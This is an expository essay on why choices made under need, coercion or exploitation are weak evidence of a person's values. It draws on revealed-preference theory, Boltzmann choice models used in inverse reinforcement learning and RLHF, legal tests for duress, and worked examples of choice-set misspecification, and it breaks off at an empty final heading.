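# Inferring human values from choices made under desperation or duress

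## What a choice shows about a person's values

Economists, psychologists and designers of AI systems often infer what people value from what they choose. Choices are plentiful and, unlike survey answers, they have consequences for the person who makes them. The method works less well for pressured choices, which are made under severe scarcity, under a threat from another person, or in danger of one's life. For example, a man with no savings and no food at home might accept a job stripping asbestos without a mask in a week when nobody else is hiring. What can an observer conclude about his values from that choice?

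If a man takes a job that could damage his lungs because he would otherwise go hungry, his choice shows that he preferred the job to hunger on that day, given what he knew. It doesn't show that he cares little about his lungs, or that he would take the same job at the same wage if he had a month's rent in the bank.

### Choice, preference, value and welfare

The man's choice to sign is an act, whereas a preference is a ranking of options. *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (Hausman 2012) distinguishes several ordinary meanings of "preference": what a person enjoys more, what they judge to be better, whom a policy favours (as in "racial preferences" in hiring), and what they would pick if they faced the options. Hausman argues that preferences in economics are mostly total comparative evaluations, which are rankings that take into account everything the person thinks relevant.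 In that sense, the man prefers the job to hunger, even after considering his fear for his lungs.

Inferring even this preference from his choice requires an assumption about his beliefs. If a soup kitchen opened nearby yesterday and he has not heard of it, his taking the job does not show whether he prefers it to a free meal.

A value is a standard that a person uses to form such rankings, such as health or providing for one's children. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a preference in the technical sense is only an ordering of two options and leaves out the reasons behind it. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so an observer who knows only the ordering will struggle to extend it to new options in a way the person would endorse. The man may be careless of his health, but his signature would fit equally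 well if he valued his health very highly and his children's dinner more.

Welfare is how well the man's life goes for him. It can differ from his preference even when he is fully informed, because he may rank the job first for the children's sake while knowing it will shorten his life.

### Revealed preference

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to study consumers' purchases without any theory of what goes on in their heads. If a shopper buys bundle *a* when she could have afforded bundle *b*, she reveals a preference for *a* over *b*. Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, rules out her buying *b* on another day when she can also afford *a*. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes this approach as a reversal of classical utility theory, which started with preferences and derived choices from them. Revealed preference theory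 starts with choices and treats a preference ordering as a formal representation of them.

A later theorem by Sydney Afriat turned the idea into a procedure. Given a finite record of prices and purchases, an analyst can check for cycles (buying *a* over *b*, *b* over *c*, and then *c* over *a*). If there are none, the analyst can construct a utility function that the shopper could have been maximising. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, stresses that this function is ordinal and not unique, because any increasing transformation of it fits the purchases just as well. The analyst can therefore rank the options but can't measure how much better one is than another.

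Applied strictly, the theory correctly concludes that the asbestos worker prefers his job to the other options he had, and little more. It always compares a choice with the available alternatives, and people make mistakes when they ignore this and treat the choice as his opinion of the job itself.

Amartya Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, also objected to the strict version, arguing that people do not always act on their own ranking of outcomes. Two prisoners who both keep silent out of a moral code behave as if each cared about the other's sentence, even if neither does. Sen also thought economists were wrong to exclude what people report about themselves. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) went further and argued that nobody can tell whether a pattern of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives,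 values or norms. Suppose the worker accepts the asbestos job in March and turns down an identical one in June. This looks like a reversal to an observer who records only "accept" or "refuse", but not to one who knows that refusing meant hunger in March and a quiet week in June. The record of acceptances and refusals is not enough to determine which description is right.

### The Boltzmann choice model

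Real people do not pick the best option every time, so a learning system needs a rule that links values to choices with some slack in it. The usual rule is the Boltzmann choice model. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give it, simplified a little, the probability that a person picks option *c* is

P(c | C) = exp(β · V(c)) / Σ exp(β · V(c′)), with the sum running over every option c′ in C.

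C is the choice set, the options the person could actually have taken. V(c) is the value of option c to them, and β, the "rationality parameter", sets how closely their choices follow value. When β is 0 they pick at random, and as β grows without limit the probability that they pick the option they value most approaches 1.

Economists call the same formula the multinomial logit, but they account for its randomness differently. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that in the economic models the person always chooses optimally, but partly for reasons the analyst cannot see. Some work in machine learning instead treats the randomness as the person's error. The difference matters for choices made under pressure, because on the economists' reading a surprising choice suggests that the analyst has missed something, such as the person having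 no food at home.

With only two options, *a* and *b*, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (V(a) − V(b))))

In a logistic choice model with β = 1, the probability of choosing one of two options depends only on the difference between their values. Suppose a job is worth −5 to a man and hunger is worth −8. The difference is 3, so he takes the job with a probability of about 95 per cent. Someone choosing between a holiday worth 8 and one worth 5 takes the better holiday with the same probability. An analyst using this model therefore can't determine from any number of such choices whether a person is choosing between two bad options or two good ones.

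To get from differences in value to levels, the analyst has to fix the value of one option by assumption. Rawat and Rust call this step "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong values even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. They describe a study of serial-fiction readers in which the researchers set the value of giving up the story to zero. That seems reasonable for readers, but the asbestos worker will go hungry if he walks away, and an analyst who sets the value of hunger to zero will conclude that the job is worth +3 to him, a positive good.

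### From behaviour and ratings to a reward function

Reward inference means estimating, from behaviour or feedback, the numerical function that a person seems to be maximising. Its oldest form in machine learning is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to collect a numerical reward. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward. The analyst specifies the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them in each, and the chance that each action leads to each next situation. The algorithm then searches for a reward function under which the person's actions would have been likely. Jeon and colleagues treat such a demonstration as a choice from the set of all courses of action the person could have demonstrated. This set is never written down, and they warn that a wrong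 guess about it can spoil the inference.

The method can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust report a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But drivers choosing between two roads home are close to the ideal case, because the map lists the options and little is at stake in any one trip.

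A reward function that fits a person's behaviour well may still be wrong, because many reward functions produce the same behaviour and can give different predictions once the environment changes. Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers writing on the AI Alignment Forum, imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of the days correctly. Similarly, a system that assumes poor workers do not mind danger could predict their job choices almost perfectly and go wrong only when their circumstances improve.

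Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of shaping language models, replaces demonstrations with comparisons. In outline it has four steps:

1. A language model produces two answers to the same prompt.
2. A rater, usually paid, reads both and marks the better one.
3. Engineers fit a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score, so that the choice model makes the raters' actual picks as probable as possible. For pairs of answers, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, the choice model is Bradley-Terry.
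4. They train the language model further, by reinforcement learning, to give answers that score highly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues place both methods in the tradition of revealed preference, because both assume that a person's choices approximately maximise some reward and then try to recover it. The engineers who adopted the economists' formula seem to worry about it less than the economists did. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts two research cultures. For econometricians, the defining challenge is identification, which means establishing whether the data can be used to distinguish the true model from rivals that fit equally well. Reinforcement learning researchers have usually owned the simulator that generates their data, and have worried about whether the algorithm will converge before the computing budget runs out. Data about people under pressure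 don't come from a simulator, and identification is the main difficulty with them.

### Four assumptions that pressure can break

An analyst who uses these formulas to infer a person's values from their choices has to assume that the system has the correct set of options. Steinhardt and Evans observe that if a system treats an action as available to someone who could not take it, it may infer that the person places a high value on not taking it. An observer who thinks the asbestos worker could have taken a warehouse job, not knowing that the warehouse had closed, will conclude that he likes danger.

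The formulas also attach V to the outcome, as though its value did not depend on the circumstances of the person choosing. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* give a counterexample from academic peer review. A senior professor with a light teaching load writes 800 words per paper, while a postdoc who works sixty hours a week and reviews at midnight writes 400. Someone who saw only the word counts would probably infer that the professor is more thorough. A model without a term for circumstances will likewise attribute the difference to the person. In the worker's case, a day's pay buys the only meal his family will have. An observer who values that pay as an average earner would can explain his acceptance only by indifference to his lungs.

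The Boltzmann model also assumes that people's errors are random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that RLHF engineers normally treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback. Random errors cancel out as data accumulate, but human errors often lean in one direction, so collecting more data doesn't remove them. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) argues that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do even when their reward is known, it cannot infer an unknown reward from behaviour alone.

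A simulation by Steinhardt and Evans shows how far off the result can be. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task that may matter to her a lot, and like many people she leaves it to the last day. Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to her daily choices. After six days of waiting, a model that assumed she acts optimally apart from random noise put nearly all its probability on her not caring about the task. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate costs and rewards too much weight, never came close to that conclusion. Hunger may likewise make the asbestos worker focus on tonight's meal rather than on a disease twenty years away. If it does so every time he chooses, seeing more of his choices will only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

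The last assumption is that the restriction on a person's options did not produce the preference. The worker may come from a town where men have never had any other kind of work, and by now he may sincerely want this kind. Philosophers call a preference formed or changed in response to restricted options an adaptive preference. If the observer has the choice set right, allows for the man's poverty and finds no mistake in his reasoning, the formula will recover his preference accurately. But the formula does not address whether a preference with that history is good evidence of what he values.

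## Telling need, coercion and exploitation apart

The asbestos worker was hungry, only one employer was hiring, and he signed. Nobody threatened him. He might well have signed too if a foreman had threatened to have him beaten for refusing, or if the employer had found out how hungry he was and halved the wage. The record of his signature would look the same in all three cases, but it would be evidence of different things.

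Need is pressure that comes from circumstances, such as hunger or illness. Coercion is pressure that another person applies, usually with a threat. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's vulnerability, often through a deal that leaves both sides better off. Philosophers and lawyers developed tests for telling these apart mainly to decide whom to blame and which agreements to enforce. The same tests can help an observer infer what a person values, but the observer will sometimes need to draw different conclusions from them, because a legally valid choice can still be poor evidence of the person's values.

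### Threats and offers

Most modern work on coercion starts from an essay that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in its entry on coercion, P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing some action A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to A with a consequence that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing A.
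4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

In a robbery, A is keeping one's wallet. The sixth condition matters to an observer. Kiener's *Coercion* describes a victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money because he pities the robber. On Nozick's account, the robber has not coerced him, and an observer who assumed he was afraid would miss his generosity.

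An ordinary sale has much the same form as a robbery, since a travel agent also proposes to do something unwelcome (withhold the holiday) unless the customer pays. Nozick separated threats from offers by comparing whichever of the two outcomes Q likes less with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. A passer-by who keeps her wallet normally comes to no harm, so the robber's proposal makes refusal worse than normal and is a threat. A customer who pays nothing normally gets no holiday, so the travel agent is making an offer. The asbestos job is also an offer by this test, because if the man turns it down, he is as hungry as he was before the employer turned up.

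Handing over a wallet at gunpoint shows only that the victim values his life more than the wallet. In the Boltzmann choice model with β set to 1, a man who values his life at 1,000 and his wallet at 5 hands over the wallet with a probability that equals 1 to more than 400 decimal places. The same is true of a man who values his life at 1,000 and his wallet at 50. Because guns work on nearly everybody, an observer can't tell from compliance which victim values his wallet more.

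A man who risks being shot to keep a wallet that holds the only photograph of his daughter reveals a great deal about what he values. But most theorists accept Nozick's fifth condition, that a threat counts as coercion only if it succeeds, so a dataset of coerced choices that used their definition would leave out every refusal. Anyone collecting evidence about values should record failed threats as well.

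### Statistical and moral baselines

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick illustrated this ambiguity with a slave owner who beats his slave every day, and who one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does A. The proposal is an offer relative to what usually happens (the statistical baseline), because refusing leaves the slave no worse off than on any other day. But it is a threat relative to what morality requires (the moral baseline), because nobody should be beating him.

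When the two baselines diverge, Nozick used whichever one the recipient prefers. Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide in every case. That goes too far. Most customers would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's view a utility company that cuts off people who don't pay would be coercing them. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* became the standard treatment, used the moral baseline in the first part of a two-part test. The proposer must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which usually means violating a right. The recipient must also have no reasonable choice but to give in. A threatened beating might meet this second condition if the demand is to sign a contract, but probably not if the demand is to commit a murder.

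Other theorists define coercion in non-moral terms. As Kiener explains, they point to a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot", which is a legitimate threat yet seems plainly coercive. They often concede that they can't directly explain, in purely non-moral terms, when coercion makes consent invalid.

An observer doesn't need to settle this dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer himself accepted several baselines and thought that the choice among them depends on what is at issue. The statistical baseline correctly identifies the options the slave was choosing between. He could do A or take a beating, and he preferred A. The moral baseline is useful for working out how to serve his interests. A system meant to do that should plan for a life in which nobody beats him, and his doing A is no evidence of what he would want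 in that life.

Threats may not be the only way to coerce. David Zimmerman, in *Coercive wage offers* (1981), considered workers choosing between a badly paid job and starvation. In his best-known example, an employer offers a destitute person on an island a job that pays barely enough to live on, while preventing anyone from building a boat. The job improves on destitution, so it passes Nozick's test as an offer. Zimmerman would instead compare it with what the person could have had without the interference, perhaps a passage to the mainland. By that comparison, the offer is coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the disagreement is largely verbal, because one can say that blocking the boats is coercive and the offer is not. Either way, the islander's acceptance shows an observer that he prefers the job to destitution, but it can't show that he prefers it to leaving,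 because the employer removed that option.

Joel Feinberg dropped baselines and measured coercion by the pressure the chooser feels. In his example, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother has sex with him. Feinberg counts the offer as coercive even though the millionaire did not cause the illness and isn't blocking other help. Critics find some of the implications awkward. For example, the threat of a pat on the back would coerce someone who is terrified of being patted. Feinberg's measure may be a poor rule for a court, but it is a good one for inferring values from a choice, because what someone does to avoid a pat depends on how bad the pat is for them.

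### Hale's argument about property

The legal scholar Robert Hale thought that coercion was far more common than any of these examples suggest. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) started from the fact that a factory owner has the right to keep other people out, and the police will enforce it. People who own nothing must therefore accept some owner's terms in order to eat. Workers can also put pressure on owners by withholding labour that the owners need. Hale used "coercion" descriptively, without implying that the pressure was wrong. He concluded that moving a factory from private to public ownership would change who applies the pressure but not how much of it there is.

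The philosopher Matt Zwolinski objects in *Are Markets Coercive?* that if every bargain is coercive, the word no longer distinguishes a company town from a competitive labour market. As a compromise, he proposes accepting that property restricts people's options and judging each restriction by how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain, and how directly one person controls another. A worker with a single possible employer and no savings fares much worse on all three counts than one with dozens of possible employers and unemployment insurance.

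Hale's argument counts against sorting choices into free ones, which reveal values, and coerced ones, which don't. Every purchase and every job depends partly on what the law allows the chooser to have. Pressure is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no label loses information an analyst could use.

### Duress in contract law

Courts have to answer yes or no on duress, because they must either enforce a contract or refuse to. The American test appears in section 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) breaks the test into three parts: the defendant made a threat, the threat was improper, and it left the victim no reasonable alternative. *Duress by Threat* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) gives the example of a supplier who withholds goods until the buyer agrees to pay more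 than the contract price. If the buyer could get identical goods elsewhere, there is no duress.

Hardship alone doesn't count as coercion. Kiener and Patterson cite a case in which the owners of a painting sold it under oppressive conditions to secure their safety. The court let the sale stand because the buyer had not caused the danger. Wertheimer defended this rule by arguing that a man on the brink of starvation wants to be able to give valid consent to an unattractive job, and that a law voiding his consent would take away one of the few useful things he has left. This is a good reason to enforce the contract, but it has no bearing on whether the terms reflect what he values.

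Kiener and Patterson also discuss two cases from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. A nightclub in financial trouble will lose $1,000 unless the owner lets a customer into the VIP area. In the first case the customer threatens to stop coming, and in the second he threatens to spread false rumours. Kiener and Patterson agree with Dougherty that the owner's consent is valid in the first case but not in the second, even though the pressure on the owner is the same. The difference is that the customer has a right to stop coming but not to spread false rumours.

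The two cases are much closer for someone inferring the owner's values. Both suggest that, when the club is short of money, the owner values $1,000 more than keeping this customer out of the VIP area. In the slander case, the owner may also be angry about being lied about. The law treats the cases differently because the threat is wrongful, but that changes little about the owner's options.

The legal answer can differ greatly from the evidential one, as a dispute between an airline and a small travel agency shows. The agency, Times Travel, sold almost only tickets to and from Pakistan, and Pakistan International Airline Corporation was the only airline operating those flights. Several agents claimed that the airline owed them commission. In September 2012 the airline cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60 and gave notice to end their existing arrangement. It was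 entitled to do both. Facing closure, the agency signed a new agreement that waived its claims.

The UK Supreme Court upheld the waiver in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Nobody disputed that the airline's pressure had caused the agency to sign, or that the agency had no reasonable alternative. The only issue was whether the pressure was illegitimate. Lord Hodge, for the majority, accepted that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress, though rarely in commercial bargaining, and he did not find the airline's conduct reprehensible in the required sense. Lord Burrows reached the same result by a different test. He would have found duress only if the airline had deliberately created or increased the agency's vulnerability and had also made its demand in bad faith. The demand was not in bad faith, because the airline genuinely believed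 that it owed nothing.

An engineer who kept every choice that a court would uphold would label this waiver as freely given, and might infer that Times Travel thought its claims were worthless. The waiver shows only that the agency preferred staying in business to pursuing the money. An observer needs to know about two of the legal elements, causation and the lack of a reasonable alternative. The legitimacy of the pressure mostly affects who should pay.

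### Exploitation and unfair prices

A seller meets a hiker lost in the desert and charges her $1,000 for a bottle of water. Both agree to the deal and gain from it, yet it still seems unfair. Wertheimer's 1996 book *Exploitation* drew attention to the puzzle in such deals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) surveys several attempts to explain what makes them unfair.

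An unequal split of the gains can suggest exploitation, but it can also point to the wrong party. If an employee produces $10 an hour, needs $2 to subsist and gets $3, the employer keeps $7 of the $8 surplus. But if the hiker values her life at $1 million, she gets about 99.9 per cent of the surplus from the water, so by this measure she is exploiting the seller. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder look instead at whether the stronger party disregards the other's basic needs. However, two very poor people can trade fairly without being able to meet each other's needs, and a rich man can get an unfair price for his yacht.

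Wertheimer's standard for a fair price is the price in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side takes special advantage of the other's ignorance or distress. This standard has trouble with ordinary pressure, since paying more for a sandwich because you forgot your lunch isn't unfair. Hillel Steiner traces exploitation to an earlier injustice, so a wage of $2 is exploitative if someone wrongly shut the worker out of better jobs, but not otherwise. Zwolinski replies that demanding a stranded traveller's entire net worth for a rescue is exploitative even if she got lost through her own poor planning. Nicholas Vrousalis argues that the core of exploitation is domination, using power over someone to enrich oneself, and that it doesn't require unfairness. Richard Arneson objects that a sandwich seller uses his customers' hunger every day and does nothing wrong if the price is fair.

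These accounts disagree about what the hiker is owed, but an observer can interpret her payment without choosing among them. She paid $1,000, so her reservation price for the water was at least that much, and it might have been $1 million. The seller chose $1,000 by guessing what he could get.

The same reasoning applies to people who sell in distress. In an example from the encyclopedia, a tourist whose hotel room has been burgled needs money at once and has only her phone left to sell. Given more time, she might get up to $1,000 for it, but she can find only one buyer. If she will now accept anything above $100 and he will pay up to $200, splitting the difference gives a price of $150. An observer who took $150 as the phone's value to her would badly misjudge what she would want for it a week later.

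Wertheimer's standard does suggest a practical check: comparing the price with what people who are not in distress pay for the same thing. John Locke used a similar comparison in the seventeenth century. He argued that if anchors normally sell for 100 pounds, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000. The extra 4,900 pounds reflects the danger to the ship and the seller's position rather than the captain's preference for anchors.

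### How outside options set a wage

A simple bargaining model shows how much of a price can come from the alternatives. Let *y* be the value of what a worker produces, and let *d* be the worker's outside option, meaning what refusal would leave him with, in money. The deal creates a surplus of *y* − *d*. If the worker's bargaining share, *a*, is the fraction of that surplus he manages to get, his wage is

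w = d + a(y − d)

The formula follows from John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, which is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. When bargaining power is unequal, economists weight the gains and maximise (w − d)^a · (y − w)^(1−a). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives a(y − w) = (1 − a)(w − d), which rearranges to the wage formula. The derivation assumes that the employer gets nothing if the worker refuses, and that each extra unit of money is worth the same to a person however much he has. The second assumption is false for people in urgent need.

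With output *y* = 100, the wages are:

| Worker's bargaining share | Outside option of 20 | Outside option of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5 | 60 | 85 |
| a = 0.1 | 28 | 73 |

The worker has the same skills and tastes in all four cases. Improving his outside option from 20 to 70 raises his wage by 25 if he gets half the surplus, and by 45 if he gets a tenth of it. His wage depends more on his outside option when his share of the surplus is smaller.

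Someone who sees only the wage can't infer what produced it. A wage of 60 fits both an outside option of 20 with a bargaining share of 0.5 and an outside option of 50 with a share of 0.2. Even an observer who knew the bargaining share couldn't separate a worker's alternatives from his dislike of the working conditions. Suppose a man could live on 20 without the job and would want another 50 to put up with asbestos dust. His lowest acceptable wage is 70, the same as that of a man who could live on 70 and doesn't mind dust, so the model predicts the same wage for both. If the observer assumes that everyone has the same alternatives, she will read the gap between a wage of 28 and a wage of 73 as a difference in how much two workers dislike danger. The wage does set an upper limit on the lowest wage a worker would accept, because a man who accepts 28 was willing to work for 28 or less.

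Employers may also deliberately worsen the worker's outside option. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer who can spend resources on "guns", their shorthand for force and threats. Force makes refusing the job worse, which loosens the worker's participation constraint (the condition that the job be at least as good for him as refusing it), so he will accept worse terms. In the model, coercion increases workers' effort and always lowers total welfare. An observer who took hard work as a sign that people like their jobs would therefore be most wrong about the most heavily coerced workers.

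In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion falls when workers have better outside options. But a labour shortage increases coercion if it raises the price of what workers produce by more than it improves those options. So we can't safely assume that workers are free to choose because they are in short supply.

Employers on the sugar islands of the British West Indies deliberately worsened workers' outside options. After slavery ended there in 1838, some people farmed small plots as squatters, which gave them an alternative to plantation wages. In *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, Dippel, Greif and Trefler model plantation owners who lobby the government to evict and jail such farmers, and they study wages and imprisonment on 14 islands up to 1913. A labourer who returned to the cane fields after an eviction showed only that he preferred plantation work to jail or to having no land.

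### What each kind of pressure lets an observer infer

To classify a choice, an observer has to find out what would have happened if the person had refused, who brought that about, and how the price compares with what people under less pressure pay or accept.

| Kind of pressure | How to recognise it | What the choice supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Refusal leaves the person in a hardship that the other party neither caused nor threatens to worsen | The person preferred the option to the hardship, given what they knew | That they would accept the same terms with more resources, or care little about what they gave up |
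| Threat, lawful or not | Another person will make refusal worse than the situation the chooser was otherwise in, or had a right to | Avoiding the threatened harm mattered more than what the person gave up | How much they valued what they gave up, or that they liked what they agreed to |
| Offer with blocked alternatives | The person making the offer also keeps the chooser from something better | The offer was better than the options still open | That it was better than the blocked options |
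| Exploitation | Both sides gain, but a vulnerable person gets much worse terms than people not in distress get | A limit: a seller would have accepted this price or less, a buyer would have paid this price or more | How much the person values the thing, since the price depends heavily on bargaining position |

Many real choices belong in more than one row. The labourer on a sugar island may have needed food, lost his plot because planters lobbied for the eviction, and then received a wage far below the value of his work. Every limit in the last column then applies. Even an observer who can't find out who caused the hardship needs to know what would have happened if the person had refused.

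## Establishing which options the person had

The asbestos worker's contract is on file, but probably nobody recorded that the warehouse had closed or that his brother had refused to lend him money. Anyone building a system to learn from his choice therefore has to assume what his other options were.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when that assumption is wrong. In their introductory example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye, and she never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and is willing to pay more for fewer peanuts.

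### How an imagined option distorts the inference

The robot in this set-up starts with a probability P(θ) for each reward function θ that the person might have. When it observes a choice *c*, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | c, C_R) ∝ P(c | θ, C_R) · P(θ)

C_R is the choice set the robot assumes the person had, and P(c | θ, C_R) is the Boltzmann probability of picking *c* from it. She actually chose from a set C_H, which does not appear in the formula, so the robot treats any option in C_R that she did not have as one she turned down.

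Suppose that a dangerous job is worth 10 − d to a man, where d is how much he minds the danger. A safe job would be worth 8 to him, and no job is worth 0. Before he chooses, the system gives equal odds to d = 1 (he hardly minds) and d = 6 (he minds a lot). With β set to 1, his acceptance of the dangerous job has these effects:

| Assumed options | Chance he accepts if d = 1 | Chance he accepts if d = 6 | Belief that he hardly minds, after he accepts |
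|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous job, safe job, no job | 73.1% | 1.8% | 97.6% |
| Dangerous job, no job | 99.99% | 98.2% | 50.5% |

If the safe job had been available, a man who minded danger would have taken it about 98 per cent of the time, so the system concludes that this man, who took the dangerous job, hardly minds danger. But if his only alternative was no job, he would almost always have accepted whether or not he minded danger, so his acceptance is almost no evidence of how much he minds it.

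More data makes the error worse. If the man accepts a second dangerous job and the system again wrongly assumes he could have taken a safe one, its estimate of the probability that he hardly minds danger rises above 99.9 per cent. With the right choice set, it would take about 200 acceptances to shift that estimate as far as one acceptance does with the wrong set.

### Five classes of error

Freedman and colleagues classify mistakes about the choice set with a letter and a number. The letter shows where the best option on either the person's list or the robot's is found. In the A classes the person had that option, and in the B classes it is only on the robot's list. The number shows how the two lists overlap. The last column gives experimental results, where regret means the reward lost because of the mistake.

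| Class | Best option | Robot's list compared with the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Real | Leaves out real options, adds none | 0.04 |
| A2 | Real | Keeps every real option, adds imaginary ones | −0.04 |
| A3 | Real | Leaves out some real options, adds imaginary ones | −0.001 |
| B2 | Imaginary | Keeps every real option, adds imaginary ones | 0.228 |
| B3 | Imaginary | Leaves out some real options, adds imaginary ones | 2.059 |

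There is no B1, because the best option on a list can't be imaginary if the list has no imaginary options. Freedman and colleagues also set aside cases where the person picks something that isn't on the robot's list. In those cases, the robot can tell that its list is wrong and fall back on a safe default.

Mistakes about pressured choices will usually belong to B2 or B3. People rarely strip asbestos without a mask when a safer job at similar pay is open to them. If a system lists a safer job among the options of a worker who did this, that job was probably never open to the worker.

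The class of an error also depends on the person's values. For a man with d = 1, the dangerous job is worth 9 and beats the safe job, so wrongly adding the safe job is an A2 error, and the conclusion to which the system assigns 97.6 per cent happens to be true. For a man with d = 6, the same addition is a B2 error, and the system is badly wrong about him. A designer can't tell which class an error belongs to without knowing d, which the system is meant to infer.

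### The gridworld experiments

To measure the damage, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person showing a robot how to cross a 20-by-20 grid. Each square contained an amount of lava between 0 and 1, and the goal was in the lower-right corner. The true reward was a weighted sum of lava touched, time spent and reaching the goal. The robot knew the weight on the goal but had to learn the weights on lava and time from the route the simulated person chose.

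For each class of error, they drew six random pairs of choice sets on each of four grids, which makes 24 cases. In each case, the simulated person demonstrated the best route in C_H. The robot formed one belief using the correct set C_H and another using the wrong set C_R, and planned a route from each. Regret is the difference in true reward between the two routes. It can be negative, because a wrong set sometimes makes the robot more confident of the right answer.

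The median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did not change how well the robot did. The averages differed mainly because of a few very bad cases. The worst case had a regret of 1.2 in A3, 1.6 in B2 and 24.7 in B3, where it accounted for about half of the total.

B3 can be so bad because it can teach the robot the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's list contains both routes and some shorter ones with about as much lava (class B2), the robot correctly learns that she dislikes lava, since she avoided the worst route, but wrongly concludes that she likes long walks. If the list leaves out the worst route and contains only her choice and some shorter routes with less lava (class B3), her choice is the longest route on the list and has the most lava, so the robot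 concludes that she wants both a long walk and lava.

Payroll data could easily produce the same result. Suppose the closed warehouse had offered safer work at better pay than the asbestos job. If a system's list of options includes the asbestos job, the warehouse and going hungry, the worker's choice still shows that he prefers some pay to none. But payroll records contain only people who took a job, so a designer who builds the list from them may leave out going hungry. The asbestos job is then the lower-paid and more dangerous of the two remaining options, and the system will infer that the worker likes low pay and danger.

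B2 errors avoid this extreme only if the person had at least two options, because the robot's list then contains something worse than what she chose. If armed guards march someone into a mine, she has only one option. Every reward function gives that "choice" a probability of 1, so a robot with the correct list would learn nothing from it. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the same problem in econometrics, noting that the contents of the choice set can entirely determine observed choices, which then carry no information about preferences.

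The simulated person in these experiments always picked the best route on her list. Real people under pressure are often frightened, tired or misinformed, and may miss the best option even on a short list. Freedman and colleagues also acknowledge that drawing choice sets at random is unrealistic. In a fifth grid they tested something closer to a human bias. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so missed one that avoided the lava. The regret was 0.666, but this was a single case built for the purpose. None of these figures can be converted into harm to a worker. The explanation of how B3 goes wrong is more useful than its average, because it follows from the update rule and doesn't depend on the grids.

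### Should a system assume a large choice set?

Freedman and colleagues tentatively advise designers to err towards a large C_R. A larger C_R is more likely to contain all of the person's real options, which makes the harmless A2 more common and the dangerous B3 rarer.

For pressured choices, this advice is good only for bad options. Adding hunger, eviction or a beating to the list protects against B3. Including one that was never a real prospect does little harm, because an option far worse than the one chosen adds almost nothing to the sum in the Boltzmann formula. But adding one attractive job that the man never had as an option moved the system's belief from 50.5 to 97.6 per cent.

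The reassuring results for class A also depend on a condition that pressure tends to break. Freedman and colleagues prove that expected regret is zero if each pair of lists is as likely to occur one way round as the other, and if the person would make the same choice from either list. But the asbestos worker would choose differently if the warehouse were hiring. A long list also makes the person less likely to pick something outside it and so alert the designer to the mistake.

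A designer who can't find out whether the safe job existed doesn't have to guess. She can give it a probability and average the two rows of the earlier table accordingly:

| Probability that the safe job was available | Belief that he hardly minds, after he accepts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 87% |

The man's acceptance of the dangerous job is also evidence about whether a safe one was available. If the designer starts with a 50 per cent probability that it was, the man's choice lowers that to about 27 per cent. This calculation is based on the assumption that men who mind danger are as likely to have a safe job on offer as men who don't.

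### Learning the restrictions from behaviour

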